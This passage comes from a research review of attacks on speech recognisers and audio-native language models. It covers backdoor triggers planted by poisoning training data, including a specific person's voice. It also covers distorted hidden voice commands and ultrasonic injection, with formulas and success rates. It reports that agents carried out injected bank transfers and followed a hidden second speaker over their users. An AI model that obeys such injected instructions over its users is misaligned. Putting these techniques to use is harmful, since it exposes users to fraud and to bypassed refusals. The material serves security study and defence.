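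The same thing happens with harmless questions. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave six open models typed problems in arithmetic, science and general knowledge, along with silence, noise or everyday sounds. They measured how often the audio changed whether an answer was correct:

$$\text{influence rate} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}}+n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N}$$

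Five seconds of silence changed 10.2% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's answers to the arithmetic problems (its influence rate), but its accuracy stayed at 79.15%. The silence must have corrected as many answers as it made wrong. The model always output its most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. Longer and louder recordings had more effect, and larger models were less affected.

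This is distraction. To act as an instruction, a sound needs a much more specific effect. Let $b$ be some behaviour, such as starting a bank transfer, and let $x\oplus s$ be a recording $x$ with the sound $s$ added. Then $s$ works as an instruction for $b$ if, for most recordings $x$ and most other sounds $s'$,

$$P(b\mid x\oplus s)\approx 1,\qquad P(b\mid x)\approx P(b\mid x\oplus s')\approx 0$$

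Noise and silence fail this test in both studies. They make various errors somewhat more likely, and different meaningless sounds have much the same effect. An attacker who wants a specific result from an untampered model has to search for a sound that produces it, usually by computing a perturbation.

### How poisoned training gives a sound a meaning

An attacker who can influence training doesn't need to search for a trigger, because training can link almost any consistent sound to a behaviour. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists triggers that researchers have already built into speech systems, including pure tones, changes of pitch or rhythm, emotional voices and the acoustics of a particular room.

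The usual method is to poison the training data. Suppose the training set $D$ contains recordings $x_i$ with correct responses $y_i$. The attacker picks a subset $P$, adds the trigger to those recordings with some operation $\tau$, and replaces their responses with the response $y^*$ that the attacker wants:

$$\tilde{D} = (D\setminus P)\cup\{(\tau(x_i),\,y^*)\}_{i\in P},\qquad \rho=\frac{|P|}{|D|}$$

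The fraction $\rho$ is the poisoning rate. The trigger is the only feature that consistently distinguishes the poisoned recordings from the others, so a model that fits the data well learns to produce $y^*$ when the trigger is present. The untouched examples train it to behave normally otherwise.

Testers then measure success with the trigger and false activation without it. If $B$ is the set of responses that count as the attacker's behaviour,

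$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[M(\tau(x_i))\in B],\qquad \text{false activation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[M(x_i)\in B]$$

They also check that the model still does its ordinary job on clean recordings, since a developer would probably notice if it didn't.

In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues used the click of a typewriter key as the trigger. Their model joined a speech encoder, WavLM, to a small language model, TinyLlama, and could transcribe a recording or describe the speaker. They poisoned 5% of the training recordings so that clicks would make the model write "This is a malicious sentence" in place of the real transcript. It did so for 99.2% of test recordings with clicks. Its word error rate on clean recordings was 2.1%, slightly lower than an unpoisoned model's 2.5%.

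In separate training runs with 7.5% poisoning, the researchers taught the model to respond to the same click by calling the speaker angry, female or 25 years old. These triggers succeeded between 93.7% and 94.4% of the time. A typewriter click has nothing to do with any of the four outputs, so the model learned the association entirely from the training data. To replace a whole transcript, the researchers had to repeat the click throughout the recording, probably because each click affects only the nearby part of the transcript.

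### Speed, emotion, noise, accent and volume

In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) used triggers to switch off refusals. They built AudioSafe, a set of 2,000 items covering nine kinds of risk, and poisoned 5% of its training portion, or at most 100 recordings. The poisoned examples paired a harmful request carrying the trigger with an answer, while the clean ones paired harmful requests with refusals. They tested Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o on AudioSafe and three public test sets, including AdvBench. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models.

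| Trigger | AudioSafe, harmful answers with trigger | AudioSafe, refusals without | AdvBench, harmful answers with trigger | AdvBench, refusals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Emotion | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| Noise | 88.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Accent | 51.1 | 98.9 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| Volume | 4.9 | 89.6 | 6.7 | 70.3 |

Changing the speed worked almost perfectly as a trigger. The poisoned training must account for most of this result, because even PJ-Break, the study that found the largest effect of fast speech on an untampered Qwen2-Audio, got harmful answers to only 33.7% of requests. Emotion and noise were nearly as reliable. Emotion succeeded more than 90% of the time in all three models when only 3% of the training examples carried the trigger. However, the paper's formula treats emotion as a quiet signal added to an existing recording,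 so the result may not apply to a speaker who is actually upset.

Accent looks like a moderately good trigger on AudioSafe on average, but results range widely, from 34.3% for Qwen2-Audio to 78.2% for MiniCPM-o. It hardly works as a trigger on AdvBench, where the poisoned models gave harmful answers to 53.0% of requests in the chosen accent but also failed to refuse 45.3% of requests without it. On MaliciousInstruct, they gave harmful answers to 8.0% of requests with the accent and failed to refuse 19.3% without it. Some of those failures to refuse may have been irrelevant or broken replies. Even so, the poisoning seems to have weakened refusals generally on new requests without giving the attacker much control over when the models fail to refuse.

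Volume failed as a trigger at every poisoning rate that Lin and colleagues tried. They conclude that the encoders are fairly insensitive to volume. The model may also have little to learn from, because a recording made louder on purpose sounds much like one made closer to the microphone. The poisoning still did damage, since the models failed to refuse 29.7% of AdvBench requests at normal volume.

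### A person's voice as the trigger

Most acoustic triggers require someone to add a sound or alter the speech while the system is in use. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, avoid this by making one person's natural voice the trigger. The attacker, who has some public recordings of the target, fine-tunes a speech model before the victim installs it. The target then sets off the planted behaviour by speaking, without further action from the attacker.

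Training had two phases. The first taught the model to tell speakers apart, which made identity more prominent in its internal states. The second paired the target's speech with the attacker's chosen output and other people's speech with correct transcripts. The main target was the actor Judi Dench. Two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with synthetic speech in a clone of her voice, were enough. All the test clips were real recordings from sessions that the researchers hadn't used in training.

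In the simplest version, the model had to replace whatever the target said with "I am hacked". The tests covered two speech recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper-medium and Nvidia's Parakeet, and two sizes of the audio-native model Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Model | Success on the target's voice | False activation, other speakers | False activation, FLEURS recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
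| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

FLEURS is a public speech dataset that was not used in training. The two Qwen models wrote the attacker's phrase for about a fifth to a quarter of its recordings, although the target wasn't speaking in any of them. The models had learned a much looser rule than "respond to this voice", and a developer would quickly notice the problem. The recognisers were far more selective than the Qwen models.

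Judi Dench was also an unusually easy target. For four other actors, success on Whisper-medium ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. People with similar voices sometimes set off the trigger too. The 16 speakers in the test who sounded most like Naomi Watts, one of these actors, did so in 10.9% of their clips. Limiting the audio to the frequency range of a telephone line cut success for Judi Dench from 90.2% to 53.2%.

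A trained voice trigger can also make a model produce an instruction for another system. Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to its transcripts of a target speaker. It did this for 93.2% of the target's clips and 1.7% of other people's. They then passed the altered transcripts to four language model agents in a simulated bank. Claude Haiku made the transfer 47.9% of the time, GPT-4o 57.3%, Claude Sonnet 70.8% and Claude Opus 82.3%. These rates cover only transcripts that contained the added request, so the whole attack would succeed on roughly 45% to 77% of the target's clips, depending on the agent.

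Reversing the meaning of what the target said was much harder than outputting a fixed phrase, because the edit depends on the words spoken. The model had to add or remove a "not" in the right place, and it managed this in 35.0% of suitable clips, compared with 3.4% for an untampered model. It also became worse at ordinary transcription, with its word error rate on FLEURS rising from 6.7% to 19.7%. Without the first training phase, success at reversing the meaning fell to 12.6%, while success with the fixed phrase changed little.

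### Why reading transcripts can't reveal the trigger

A trigger that doesn't change the spoken words doesn't change an accurate transcript either, so a filter that checks only the transcript can't detect it. For example, if two people with different voices use the same words to ask to move a dentist appointment to Friday, a compromised audio-native model could treat their requests differently even though the transcripts are identical.

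The transcript may still show other parts of the attack. In *Hidden in the Noise*, the speaker states the harmful request plainly, so a competent filter could block it without knowing about the trigger. An auditor reading the training data might also notice harmful requests followed by helpful answers. In the bank experiment, the added request appears in the transcript that the agent receives, and comparing it with a transcript from a separate, trustworthy recogniser would show that the speaker never said it. But none of this text shows that one person's voice triggered the behaviour. An investigator would have to sort the recordings by speaker to find that out. An audio-native model that acts directly on what it hears may leave no altered transcript.

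All of these attacks make the strong assumption that the attacker can influence training. A jailbreaker needs only an account, and someone planting a hidden instruction needs only to get the model to process a sound. An attacker who wants a trained trigger has to poison data that a developer will use, work inside the company, or publish a tampered model that others adopt. Researchers planted every trigger described here, so the results show what such an attacker could do, but not how often such attacks happen.

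Poisoning one component is sometimes enough to compromise a whole system. When Fortier and colleagues put their poisoned encoder into a new system and trained the rest on clean data, the click still made the system label speakers as angry 63.5% of the time, but it no longer changed the transcript. Later training can erase a trigger. After Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned the compromised Whisper-medium on ordinary speech, its trigger worked at most 2.3% of the time, so the attack on Whisper depends on the victim using the model as supplied. Fine-tuning weakened the attack less on the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni, where average success for two targets fell only from 46.5% to 32.5% after training on one of the same datasets.

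### Choosing a behaviour or only causing errors

The best evidence that a trigger can select a behaviour comes from experiments that keep the sound the same and change what it does. In these experiments, the typewriter click worked with four different outputs. A person's voice reliably triggered a fixed phrase and a bank transfer request, but triggered a reversed meaning only about a third of the time. In *Hidden in the Noise*, speed, emotion and noise were each very effective at triggering answers to harmful requests. They could probably trigger other behaviours, but the study tested only that one. Accent gave partial control at best. Volume gave almost none, and poisoning with it mainly made the models less reliable.

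A model can also recognise a trigger precisely and respond with nothing more useful than failure. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, tampered with general-purpose speech encoders that other developers adapt to their own tasks. Their attacker doesn't know what those tasks will be and so can't choose a particular output. The training instead minimises

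$$\kappa\,D\big(E(x\oplus s),\,v\big)+L_{\text{clean}}$$

where $E$ is the output of one layer of the encoder, $D$ measures distance, $L_{\text{clean}}$ preserves performance on ordinary recordings and $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two terms. The vector $v$ is the same for every recording. Whenever the trigger $s$ sounds, the encoder output moves towards $v$ and loses most of its information about the speech.

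A siren trigger raised the word error rate of a recogniser built on the tampered encoder from 11.4% to 98.4%. The siren barely affected an untampered recogniser, whose error rate was 14.4%. Performance also fell sharply on eight other tasks, including identifying speakers and recognising emotions. The attack still worked when one loudspeaker in a room played the speech and another played the siren, with an error rate of 82.7%.

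In a further experiment, Yun and colleagues used a beep followed by a bark as the trigger. That sequence raised the recogniser's error rate to 81.9%, while neither sound alone raised it above 14.9% and a bark followed by a beep gave 12.5%. The recogniser had learned to respond to the two sounds in a particular order. But the trigger could only stop it from working, so an attacker could use it to disable a voice assistant or a voice-based security check, but not to make an agent transfer money to a chosen account.

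The evidence from emotion recognition systems is less clear. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (Huang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) used a short piece of synthetic speech as a trigger for the label "angry". These systems are classifiers, not language models, but they rely on the same kinds of speech encoder. When 60% of the training recordings carried the trigger, average success ranged from 53.1% on a Mandarin dataset to 96.3% on an Arabic one. That poisoning rate is 12 times the 5% in *Hidden in the Noise*, and the success rates include recordings that were already angry.

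The paper's example also casts doubt on how specific the trigger was. On a French dataset with seven emotions, one poisoned system correctly labelled an average of only 2.0% of the triggered recordings for each emotion. If the trigger had reliably produced "angry", the system would have labelled the angry recordings correctly, which alone would have raised the average to about 14%. In this example, the trigger seems to have produced several different wrong labels, which is closer to general failure than to the specific command that Huang and colleagues tried to plant.

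## Commands disguised as noise or carried by ultrasound

Unlike trained triggers, hidden voice commands don't require the attacker to tamper with the model, because they consist of ordinary words that a speech system already handles. The attacker only has to get those words to the machine without people nearby understanding them. Researchers have found two main ways to do this. One is to distort a recording so that people can't understand it but speech software still recognizes the words. The other is to shift speech to frequencies above human hearing, which the victim's own microphone then shifts back into the audible range.

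### What a speech recogniser throws away

Most speech recognisers of the 2010s started from the short-time spectrum described at the start of this report. They added up the energy in each mel band, took logarithms, and summarised the overall shape with a few numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients:

$$E_b=\sum_k H_b(k)\,S(t,k),\qquad c_j=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log E_b\,\cos\left(\frac{\pi j\,(b-\tfrac12)}{B}\right)$$

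Here $S(t,k)$ is the energy at frequency $k$ in window $t$, $H_b(k)$ is the weight of that frequency in band $b$, and $B$ is the number of bands. The recogniser keeps only the first few values of $c_j$.

Each step loses information. The spectrum records the strength of each frequency but not its phase, the point in its cycle where the wave starts. Adding up the energy in a band hides which frequencies supplied it. Dropping the later coefficients smooths away fine detail, including much of the evidence of pitch.

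The open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx reduces each window of sound to 13 coefficients, and each new window brings in 160 new samples. An attacker can therefore adjust 160 values to reproduce 13, so a huge range of waveforms will work, and some of them barely sound like speech.

### From "Cocaine Noodles" to noise

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) exploited the fact that speech recognisers discard information when they convert audio into features. The title is a phrase that Google Now, Google's voice assistant at the time, often mistook for "OK Google". The researchers computed the features of a spoken command, then rebuilt a waveform from them, with noise in place of everything the features had left out. They made the features coarser until the result was hard for people to understand but Google's recogniser could still transcribe it.

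The researchers tested five commands on a Samsung Galaxy S4 phone about 30 cm from a pair of speakers in a quiet room. All the distorted commands they had selected worked, including ones to place a call, send a text message and open a website.

The researchers paid online workers to transcribe the recordings, with a small bonus for correct answers. More than 95% transcribed the original "OK Google" perfectly. Transcriptions of the distorted version included "cookie coo coo", "I can't go back" and "Open Google". The researchers scored each answer by dividing the number of speech sounds it got wrong by the number of sounds in the command. The median was 0 for the original and 1 for the distorted version, so a typical answer to the distorted version had as many errors as the command had sounds. Longer commands were easier to guess, and more people recognised "Facebook" than the name of a less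 popular website.

These are best cases for the attacker, because the researchers preferred commands that early listeners had found difficult. But the test helped the listeners, who knew they were listening for speech and could replay the audio.

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues repeated the attack on Google's updated recogniser in a larger 2016 study, *Hidden Voice Commands*. They placed an iPhone 6 and a Galaxy S4 about three metres from the speakers and played recorded background noise. Each percentage for the phones comes from 40 trials, and each percentage for listeners comes from at least 260 transcriptions.

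| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | Listeners, normal | Listeners, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack clearly succeeded with "OK Google", since the phones recognized the distorted command as well as the original, while listeners' understanding fell to a quarter of its former level. "Call 911" failed completely as a hidden command. Nearly everyone understood the distorted version, which the researchers had judged unintelligible, but the phones usually didn't. The researchers suggest that American listeners may expect to hear the phrase. The failure also shows that attackers are poor judges of whether strangers will understand their recordings, because they already know the words.

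Carlini and colleagues then tried a stronger attack on Sphinx, using full knowledge of its workings. They no longer started from recorded speech. They worked out what features Sphinx expected for each sound in the command, then searched for a waveform $x$ whose features $F(x)$ came close to that target $y$:

$$\min_x \lVert F(x)-y\rVert^2$$

They also made each speech sound much shorter than normal, because this affects Sphinx less than it affects people. Finally, they played the result through a loudspeaker, recorded it, and corrected the target for the changes the loudspeaker had introduced.

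Sphinx recognised one command disguised as noise in 82 of 100 playings. Listeners transcribed similar commands 377 times, and the researchers judged only one transcription to have the right meaning, compared with 74% of transcriptions of normal speech. In another test, the researchers placed a hidden command between two normal sentences, and only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. The rest apparently took it for noise.

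This near-perfect disguise worked under much narrower conditions than the first attack, on Google's phones. The command took 32 hours to produce and was made for one recogniser and one loudspeaker, placed half a metre from the microphone in an almost silent room. The first attack needed no knowledge of the recogniser's inner workings and worked from three metres, but about a quarter of listeners understood even its two better-disguised commands.

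### Distortions that work on many recognisers

In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) looked for distortions that would work on almost any recogniser. They used four: reversing very short stretches of sound, scrambling the phase, adding high frequencies that the software later filters out, and speeding up the speech.

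A short calculation shows why the first one works. Let $x[n]$ be a window of $N$ samples with spectrum $X(k)$, and let $x'[n]=x[N-1-n]$ be the same window played backwards. Then

$$X'(k)=e^{2\pi ik/N}\,\overline{X(k)},\qquad |X'(k)|=|X(k)|$$

where the bar marks the complex conjugate. Reversal changes only the phase, which the recogniser discards. The listener, however, gets a sharp jump at the end of every reversed stretch, which makes the speech sound harsh and broken. In practice the match is only approximate, because the reversed stretches are much shorter than the recogniser's own windows. The attacker therefore has to produce many versions and keep those that the recogniser still accepts.

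Abdullah and colleagues did this for two systems that identify speakers and ten speech recognition systems, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They found at least one working version of every phrase for every system they tried it on. They report this as a 100% success rate, which does not mean that every distorted recording worked. They produced about 20,000 recordings that the recognisers transcribed correctly.

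They then played recordings aloud to seven of the recognisers, with the microphone about 30 cm from the speaker. For most systems, they used the worst-sounding version of each of four phrases, such as "open the door".

| Recogniser | Correct after playback |
|---|---|
| Bing | 4 of 4 |
| Google | 4 of 4 |
| Houndify | 3 of 4 |
| IBM | 3 of 4 |
| Wit.ai | 2 of 4 |
| Mozilla DeepSpeech | 15 of 15 |
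| Kaldi-DNN | 4 of 4, after replacing the first recordings |

The first recordings for Kaldi-DNN all failed, and the researchers replaced them with less distorted ones. The recordings for DeepSpeech were a random sample, not the worst-sounding ones. The attack still worked on a wider range of systems than earlier attacks did. However, choosing the worst-sounding recording doesn't measure how many strangers can understand it, and the "Call 911" result shows how much the two can differ.

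DeepSpeech is the closest of these systems to an audio-native model, because its network learns its own features from a spectrogram. Modern models may give an attacker fewer ways to distort a command without changing the model's input. Qwen3.5-Omni starts from 128 band energies for every 160 new samples, whereas Sphinx kept 13 coefficients. But those energies contain no phase either, so a model might still recognize commands distorted mainly in phase. None of these three studies tested a language model.

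### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

People can hear a distorted command and may wonder what the noise was. They can't hear ultrasound, which is sound above about 20,000 Hz. Speech software discards such high frequencies, so an ultrasonic attack depends on a flaw in the microphone hardware. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) exploited this flaw to control phones and other devices with inaudible commands.

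The attacker begins with amplitude modulation, the method that AM radio uses. A steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, has frequency $f_c$, and its strength rises and falls with the speech signal $m(t)$:

$$s(t)=a\,[1+d\,m(t)]\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

The constant $a$ sets the overall loudness, and $d$ sets how strongly the speech varies the carrier. All the energy in $s(t)$ lies near $f_c$, so it is inaudible.

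An ideal microphone would produce an electrical signal exactly proportional to the sound. A real microphone and its amplifier respond slightly unevenly, and a squared term describes most of the difference:

$$s_{\text{out}}(t)=A\,s(t)+B\,s^2(t)$$

For ordinary sounds, the second term is a small distortion that nobody notices. For the modulated carrier, the identity $\cos^2\theta=\tfrac12(1+\cos 2\theta)$ gives

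$$s^2(t)=\frac{a^2}{2}\left[1+2d\,m(t)+d^2m^2(t)\right]\left[1+\cos(4\pi f_c t)\right]$$

The microphone circuit then passes the signal through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. It removes $A\,s(t)$, which lies near $f_c$, and everything multiplied by $\cos(4\pi f_c t)$, which lies near $2f_c$. What remains is

$$\frac{Ba^2}{2}+Ba^2d\,m(t)+\frac{Ba^2d^2}{2}\,m^2(t)$$

The first term is constant and carries no sound. The second is the original speech, now at its normal frequencies. The manufacturer included the filter to keep ultrasound out, but it acts too late, because the microphone has already created audible-frequency speech inside the device, even though no such sound existed in the room.

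The third term is distortion. If $m(t)$ is a pure tone at 400 Hz, its square contains a tone at 800 Hz. Zhang and colleagues saw this extra tone, and others at higher multiples, when they tested a Nexus 7 tablet. At some carrier frequencies the extra tones were stronger than the original, and speech recognition failed.

The formula also helps explain why the attack has a short range. The recovered speech is proportional to $a^2$, so halving the amplitude of the ultrasound cuts the amplitude of the recovered speech to a quarter. In open air, doubling the distance roughly halves the sound pressure. An audible voice therefore loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while the recovered speech loses about 12. Air also absorbs ultrasound more than it absorbs ordinary speech.

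### The range and equipment of DolphinAttack

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device and seven voice systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and an Audi's voice controls. They tried both waking assistants with their usual phrases and giving commands to assistants that were already awake. A trial counted only if the system recognised every word. The table gives the greatest working distances in centimetres for some devices.

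| Device | Command | Wake phrase |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 | 110 |
| Amazon Echo | 165 | 165 |
| Apple Watch | 111 | 164 |
| Nexus 7 | 88 | 87 |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | 36 | 56 |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 | 12 |
| Audi Q3 | 10 | – |
| iPhone 6s | 4 | 12 |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 |

Five of these devices ran Siri, yet the attack's range varied among them from 2 cm to 175 cm, so the hardware mattered at least as much as the speech software. The best carrier frequency also varied by device, so an attacker would have to study the target's device model beforehand.

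A bulky setup of a signal generator, a power amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker produced 125 decibels at a distance of 10 cm. The researchers also built a portable version, with a range of 27 cm, from a Galaxy S6 Edge phone and less than three dollars' worth of parts. Without the added amplifier, the phone could attack an Apple Watch from 2 cm away. At some settings, part of the signal leaked into the audible range and sounded like crickets.

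Background noise reduced success for longer commands. The Apple Watch responded to "Hey Siri" in 100% of trials with office or café noise and 90% with street noise. For "Turn on airplane mode", the rate fell from 100% in the office to 80% in the café and 30% in the street.

Siri also checked whether the wake phrase came from its owner. The researchers trained it on one synthetic voice and then played the phrase in 89 others, and 35 of them woke it. An attacker who had no recording of the owner could therefore try many voices.

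### Long requests from an ordinary loudspeaker

These commands contained only a few words, but a jailbreak may need several sentences, and one garbled word can spoil it. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) aimed to send these longer requests from ordinary loudspeakers at frequencies between 17,000 and 22,000 Hz, which many consumer speakers can produce, though unevenly.

To keep the speech clear, they measured how several combinations of loudspeaker, room and microphone altered a series of test tones, and averaged the results in a matrix $M$. They then looked for a signal $X$ that would come out close to the speech they wanted, $W$:

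$$\min_X \lVert MX-W\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert X\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises errors in the recovered speech. The second prevents extreme corrections, which would amplify noise. This method can't remove all the distortion, because squaring a signal that contains several tones creates new frequencies from each pair, and a matrix measured one tone at a time can't describe them. The published derivation also drops the $m^2(t)$ term. With the correction, speech recognition still got only 2.1% to 4.3% of the words wrong in tests with four kinds of background noise.

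In the standard test, a HiVi loudspeaker played 50 harmful requests from AdvBench to an iPhone 14 Pro one metre away. Seven of the nine target models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek, were text models that received only transcripts of the recordings from a speech recognition service. The other two, GLM-4-Voice and Qwen-Omni-Turbo, were audio-native.

An automatic judge decided whether each answer was a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it was on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined score was

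$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-r_i)\,\frac{u_i+v_i}{2}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the ratings for specificity and persuasiveness. GLM-4-Voice answered 98% of the requests, with a combined score of 0.81. Qwen-Omni-Turbo answered 58%, with a score of 0.50.

Much of this was due to the wording of the requests, since the ultrasound hid them but did not stop the models from refusing. Ling and colleagues sent five differently worded sets of jailbreaks through the same hidden channel. Depending on the set, GLM-4-Voice answered between 22% and 98% of requests, and Qwen-Omni-Turbo between 6% and 58%. With Grok-4, removing the instructions that surrounded each request cut the share it answered from 78% to 18%.

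If that is right, typing the same words should work about as well. It did for jailbreaks that the researchers developed on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and used against the same model, of which 93% succeeded when typed and 96% through the hidden channel. But jailbreaks developed on other models worked about twice as often on Llama through the hidden channel as when typed, for example 54% against 24%. There is no obvious reason why hidden delivery would make the same words more effective, and the researchers don't explain the gap. They also don't report how the two audio-native models responded to the same requests in audible speech, so their results can't show how hiding the requests affected their success rate.

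The range was longer than DolphinAttack's. Against Grok-4, the share of requests answered fell only from 78% at one metre to 76% at four metres. It fell to 70% when the loudspeaker stood at a right angle to the phone.

### Could people hear it?

Ling and colleagues also tested 32 people aged 21 to 63. Each person heard two labelled recordings, one with background sound alone and one with the hidden request added. They then heard an unlabelled recording and had to say which one it matched. Someone who heard no difference would be right half the time.

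| Background | Correct matches | Rated similarity, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 52.1% | 4.995 |
| Office | 47.5% | 4.985 |
| Restaurant | 48.3% | 4.985 |
| Park | 52.5% | 4.970 |
| Street | 49.2% | 4.920 |

None of these rates differs significantly from 50%. The reported significance levels match 192 judgments for each background, or six per person. Across all 960 judgments, the success rate was almost exactly 50%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The test could therefore have missed one or two people who heard the signal reliably, but not many more.

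A bigger limitation is that the youngest participant was 21, and high-frequency hearing declines with age. Zhang and colleagues had avoided frequencies between 18,000 and 20,000 Hz because children can hear them, but the signal in *Sirens' Whisper* includes that range. The study is good evidence that most adults wouldn't notice the attack, but a child or teenager in the room might.

### Commands played while the user is speaking

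A third party who attacks a voice agent will often have to compete with the user's voice. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) measured what happens when both speak at once. The researchers wrote 200 pairs of instructions, each with a harmless request from the user and a harmful one from the attacker. For instance, the user might ask the agent to pay a water bill while the attacker asks it to approve all future transfers. They disguised the attacker's voice in ten ways, made it louder, and overlaid it on the user's.

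Eleven models received the mixed audio and could call simulated tools for banking, messaging and other tasks. Another language model, Qwen-Max, judged whether each agent followed the attacker and whether it did what the user wanted. The table gives both rates as percentages averaged over the models, along with the attack's success rate on Gemini 3 Pro.

| Disguise | Attack success, average | Attack success, Gemini 3 Pro | User's request completed, average |
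|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | 81.55 | 92.0 | 11.55 |
| Pulse | 75.50 | 91.0 | 18.32 |
| Foreign language | 72.36 | 90.5 | 17.14 |
| High frequency | 70.55 | 86.5 | 34.27 |
| Dialect | 56.18 | 70.5 | 27.77 |
| Noise texture | 48.95 | 74.0 | 18.14 |
| Faster speech | 42.32 | 78.5 | 27.14 |
| Spectral scramble | 32.95 | 66.0 | 33.09 |
| Spectral inversion | 7.59 | 26.0 | 42.23 |
| Whisper | 5.77 | 16.0 | 22.55 |
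| All ten | 49.37 | 69.10 | 25.22 |

Only two of the ten disguises, DolphinAttack and high frequency, are meant to be inaudible. Five others distort the speech so that it resembles noise or background sound, and these are the closest to the commands in *Hidden Voice Commands*. The other three, a foreign language, a dialect and faster speech, leave the words audible and hide them only from people who can't follow them.

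Results for the distorted versions ranged from 5.77% to 75.50%. These models can evidently extract instructions from some badly distorted speech, but they often fail when the disguise is enough to confuse people. Whispering did poorly here, while whispered requests succeeded in PJ-Break. The two results are compatible because the model in PJ-Break had no second voice to follow.

An attack could keep the agents from completing the user's request even when they did not follow the attacker. Without an attack, the agents completed about 76% of users' requests. With the whisper, they completed about 23% and followed the attacker in about 6% of trials, so in at least 71% of trials they did neither.

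The attack's wording also affected its success. Each hidden instruction opened with one of six short phrases that imitated a system notice or a change of task. Average success rates ranged from 19.72% for the weakest phrase to 60.79% for the strongest. The researchers report no results for the same instructions in an undisguised voice, so their experiment can't show how much each disguise lowered the success rate.

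### Are better models easier to attack?

Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, with an average attack success rate of 69.10%, but it was also one of the most capable, completing 93.0% of users' requests when there was no attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was at the low end of both measures, with 26.95% attack success and 42.0% of ordinary requests completed. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at picking up both the user's instructions and the attacker's.

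The correlation between the two measures across the eleven models is 0.79, which supports this suggestion, though it falls to 0.63 without Flash-Lite. A model that can't follow its user's instructions will rarely follow an attacker's either, so its low score doesn't mean it is secure.

But a model could perform well without being so vulnerable. Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 93.5% of ordinary requests, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, and followed the attacker in only 45.10% of trials. Under attack, Gemini completed 41.0% of users' requests, the highest rate of any model. These figures suggest that understanding speech and deciding whose instructions to follow are partly separate abilities, and that a developer could improve the second without giving up the first.

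### The missing microphone in the digital tests

DolphinAttack had the highest average of any disguise, 81.55%, but the result raises a question about the test method. A real ultrasonic attack depends on a microphone to recover the speech, and the digital tests gave the models audio files without passing them through one.

If the researchers had simply added the ultrasonic signal to an audio file, ordinary resampling would have removed it, and the model would have received only the user's voice. Resampling doesn't square the signal, so it wouldn't have recovered the speech hidden in the ultrasound.

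That can't be what happened. Agents completed only 11.55% of users' requests during this attack, so something at audible frequencies must have interfered. The researchers probably simulated the microphone's response or recorded the signal through a real one, but they don't describe either step, and their published formula stops at the modulated ultrasound. Careless resampling could also have folded high frequencies down into the audible range, but it probably wouldn't have produced clear speech.

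If a simulated microphone recovered the speech cleanly, the models received a nearly normal voice giving an order. That would explain why DolphinAttack beat all the audible disguises, which distorted the speech. DolphinAttack's 81.55% would then measure how often models obey a second voice that reaches them, not how often ultrasound gets through a real microphone. The 70.55% for the high-frequency attack has the same problem.

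The physical tests are better evidence on that point. Liu and colleagues attacked a Doubao AI smartphone, a commercial device with a built-in voice agent, while 20 volunteers from their laboratory asked it to check the weather and plan a route. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Volunteers often noticed the distorted commands, and sometimes noticed speech in dialect but didn't understand it. The ultrasonic equipment was much like that used in 2017: a signal generator, a power amplifier and a special loudspeaker.

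In another physical test, the researchers placed the source half a metre from the device and varied its direction. The average success rate across all ten disguises fell from 69% when the source faced the microphone to 28% at a right angle. The 69% is well above the 49.37% average of the digital tests, although playing sound through the air usually weakens an attack. The two tests therefore probably differed in more than the playback, perhaps in which models took part. For distances between two and five metres, the evidence is limited to 12 trials of foreign-language commands, 10 of which succeeded.

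### What a transcript would show

All these attacks deliver words to the model that the user doesn't hear or doesn't understand. Because they contain words, unlike most of the trained triggers in the previous section, a transcript-based safeguard has a chance of catching them.

Once the microphone has recovered speech from ultrasound, the recording contains it at normal frequencies, and any good speech recogniser can transcribe it. The seven text models in *Sirens' Whisper* acted on such transcripts. A filter between the recogniser and the model would have received the same words as the model, including the harmful request.

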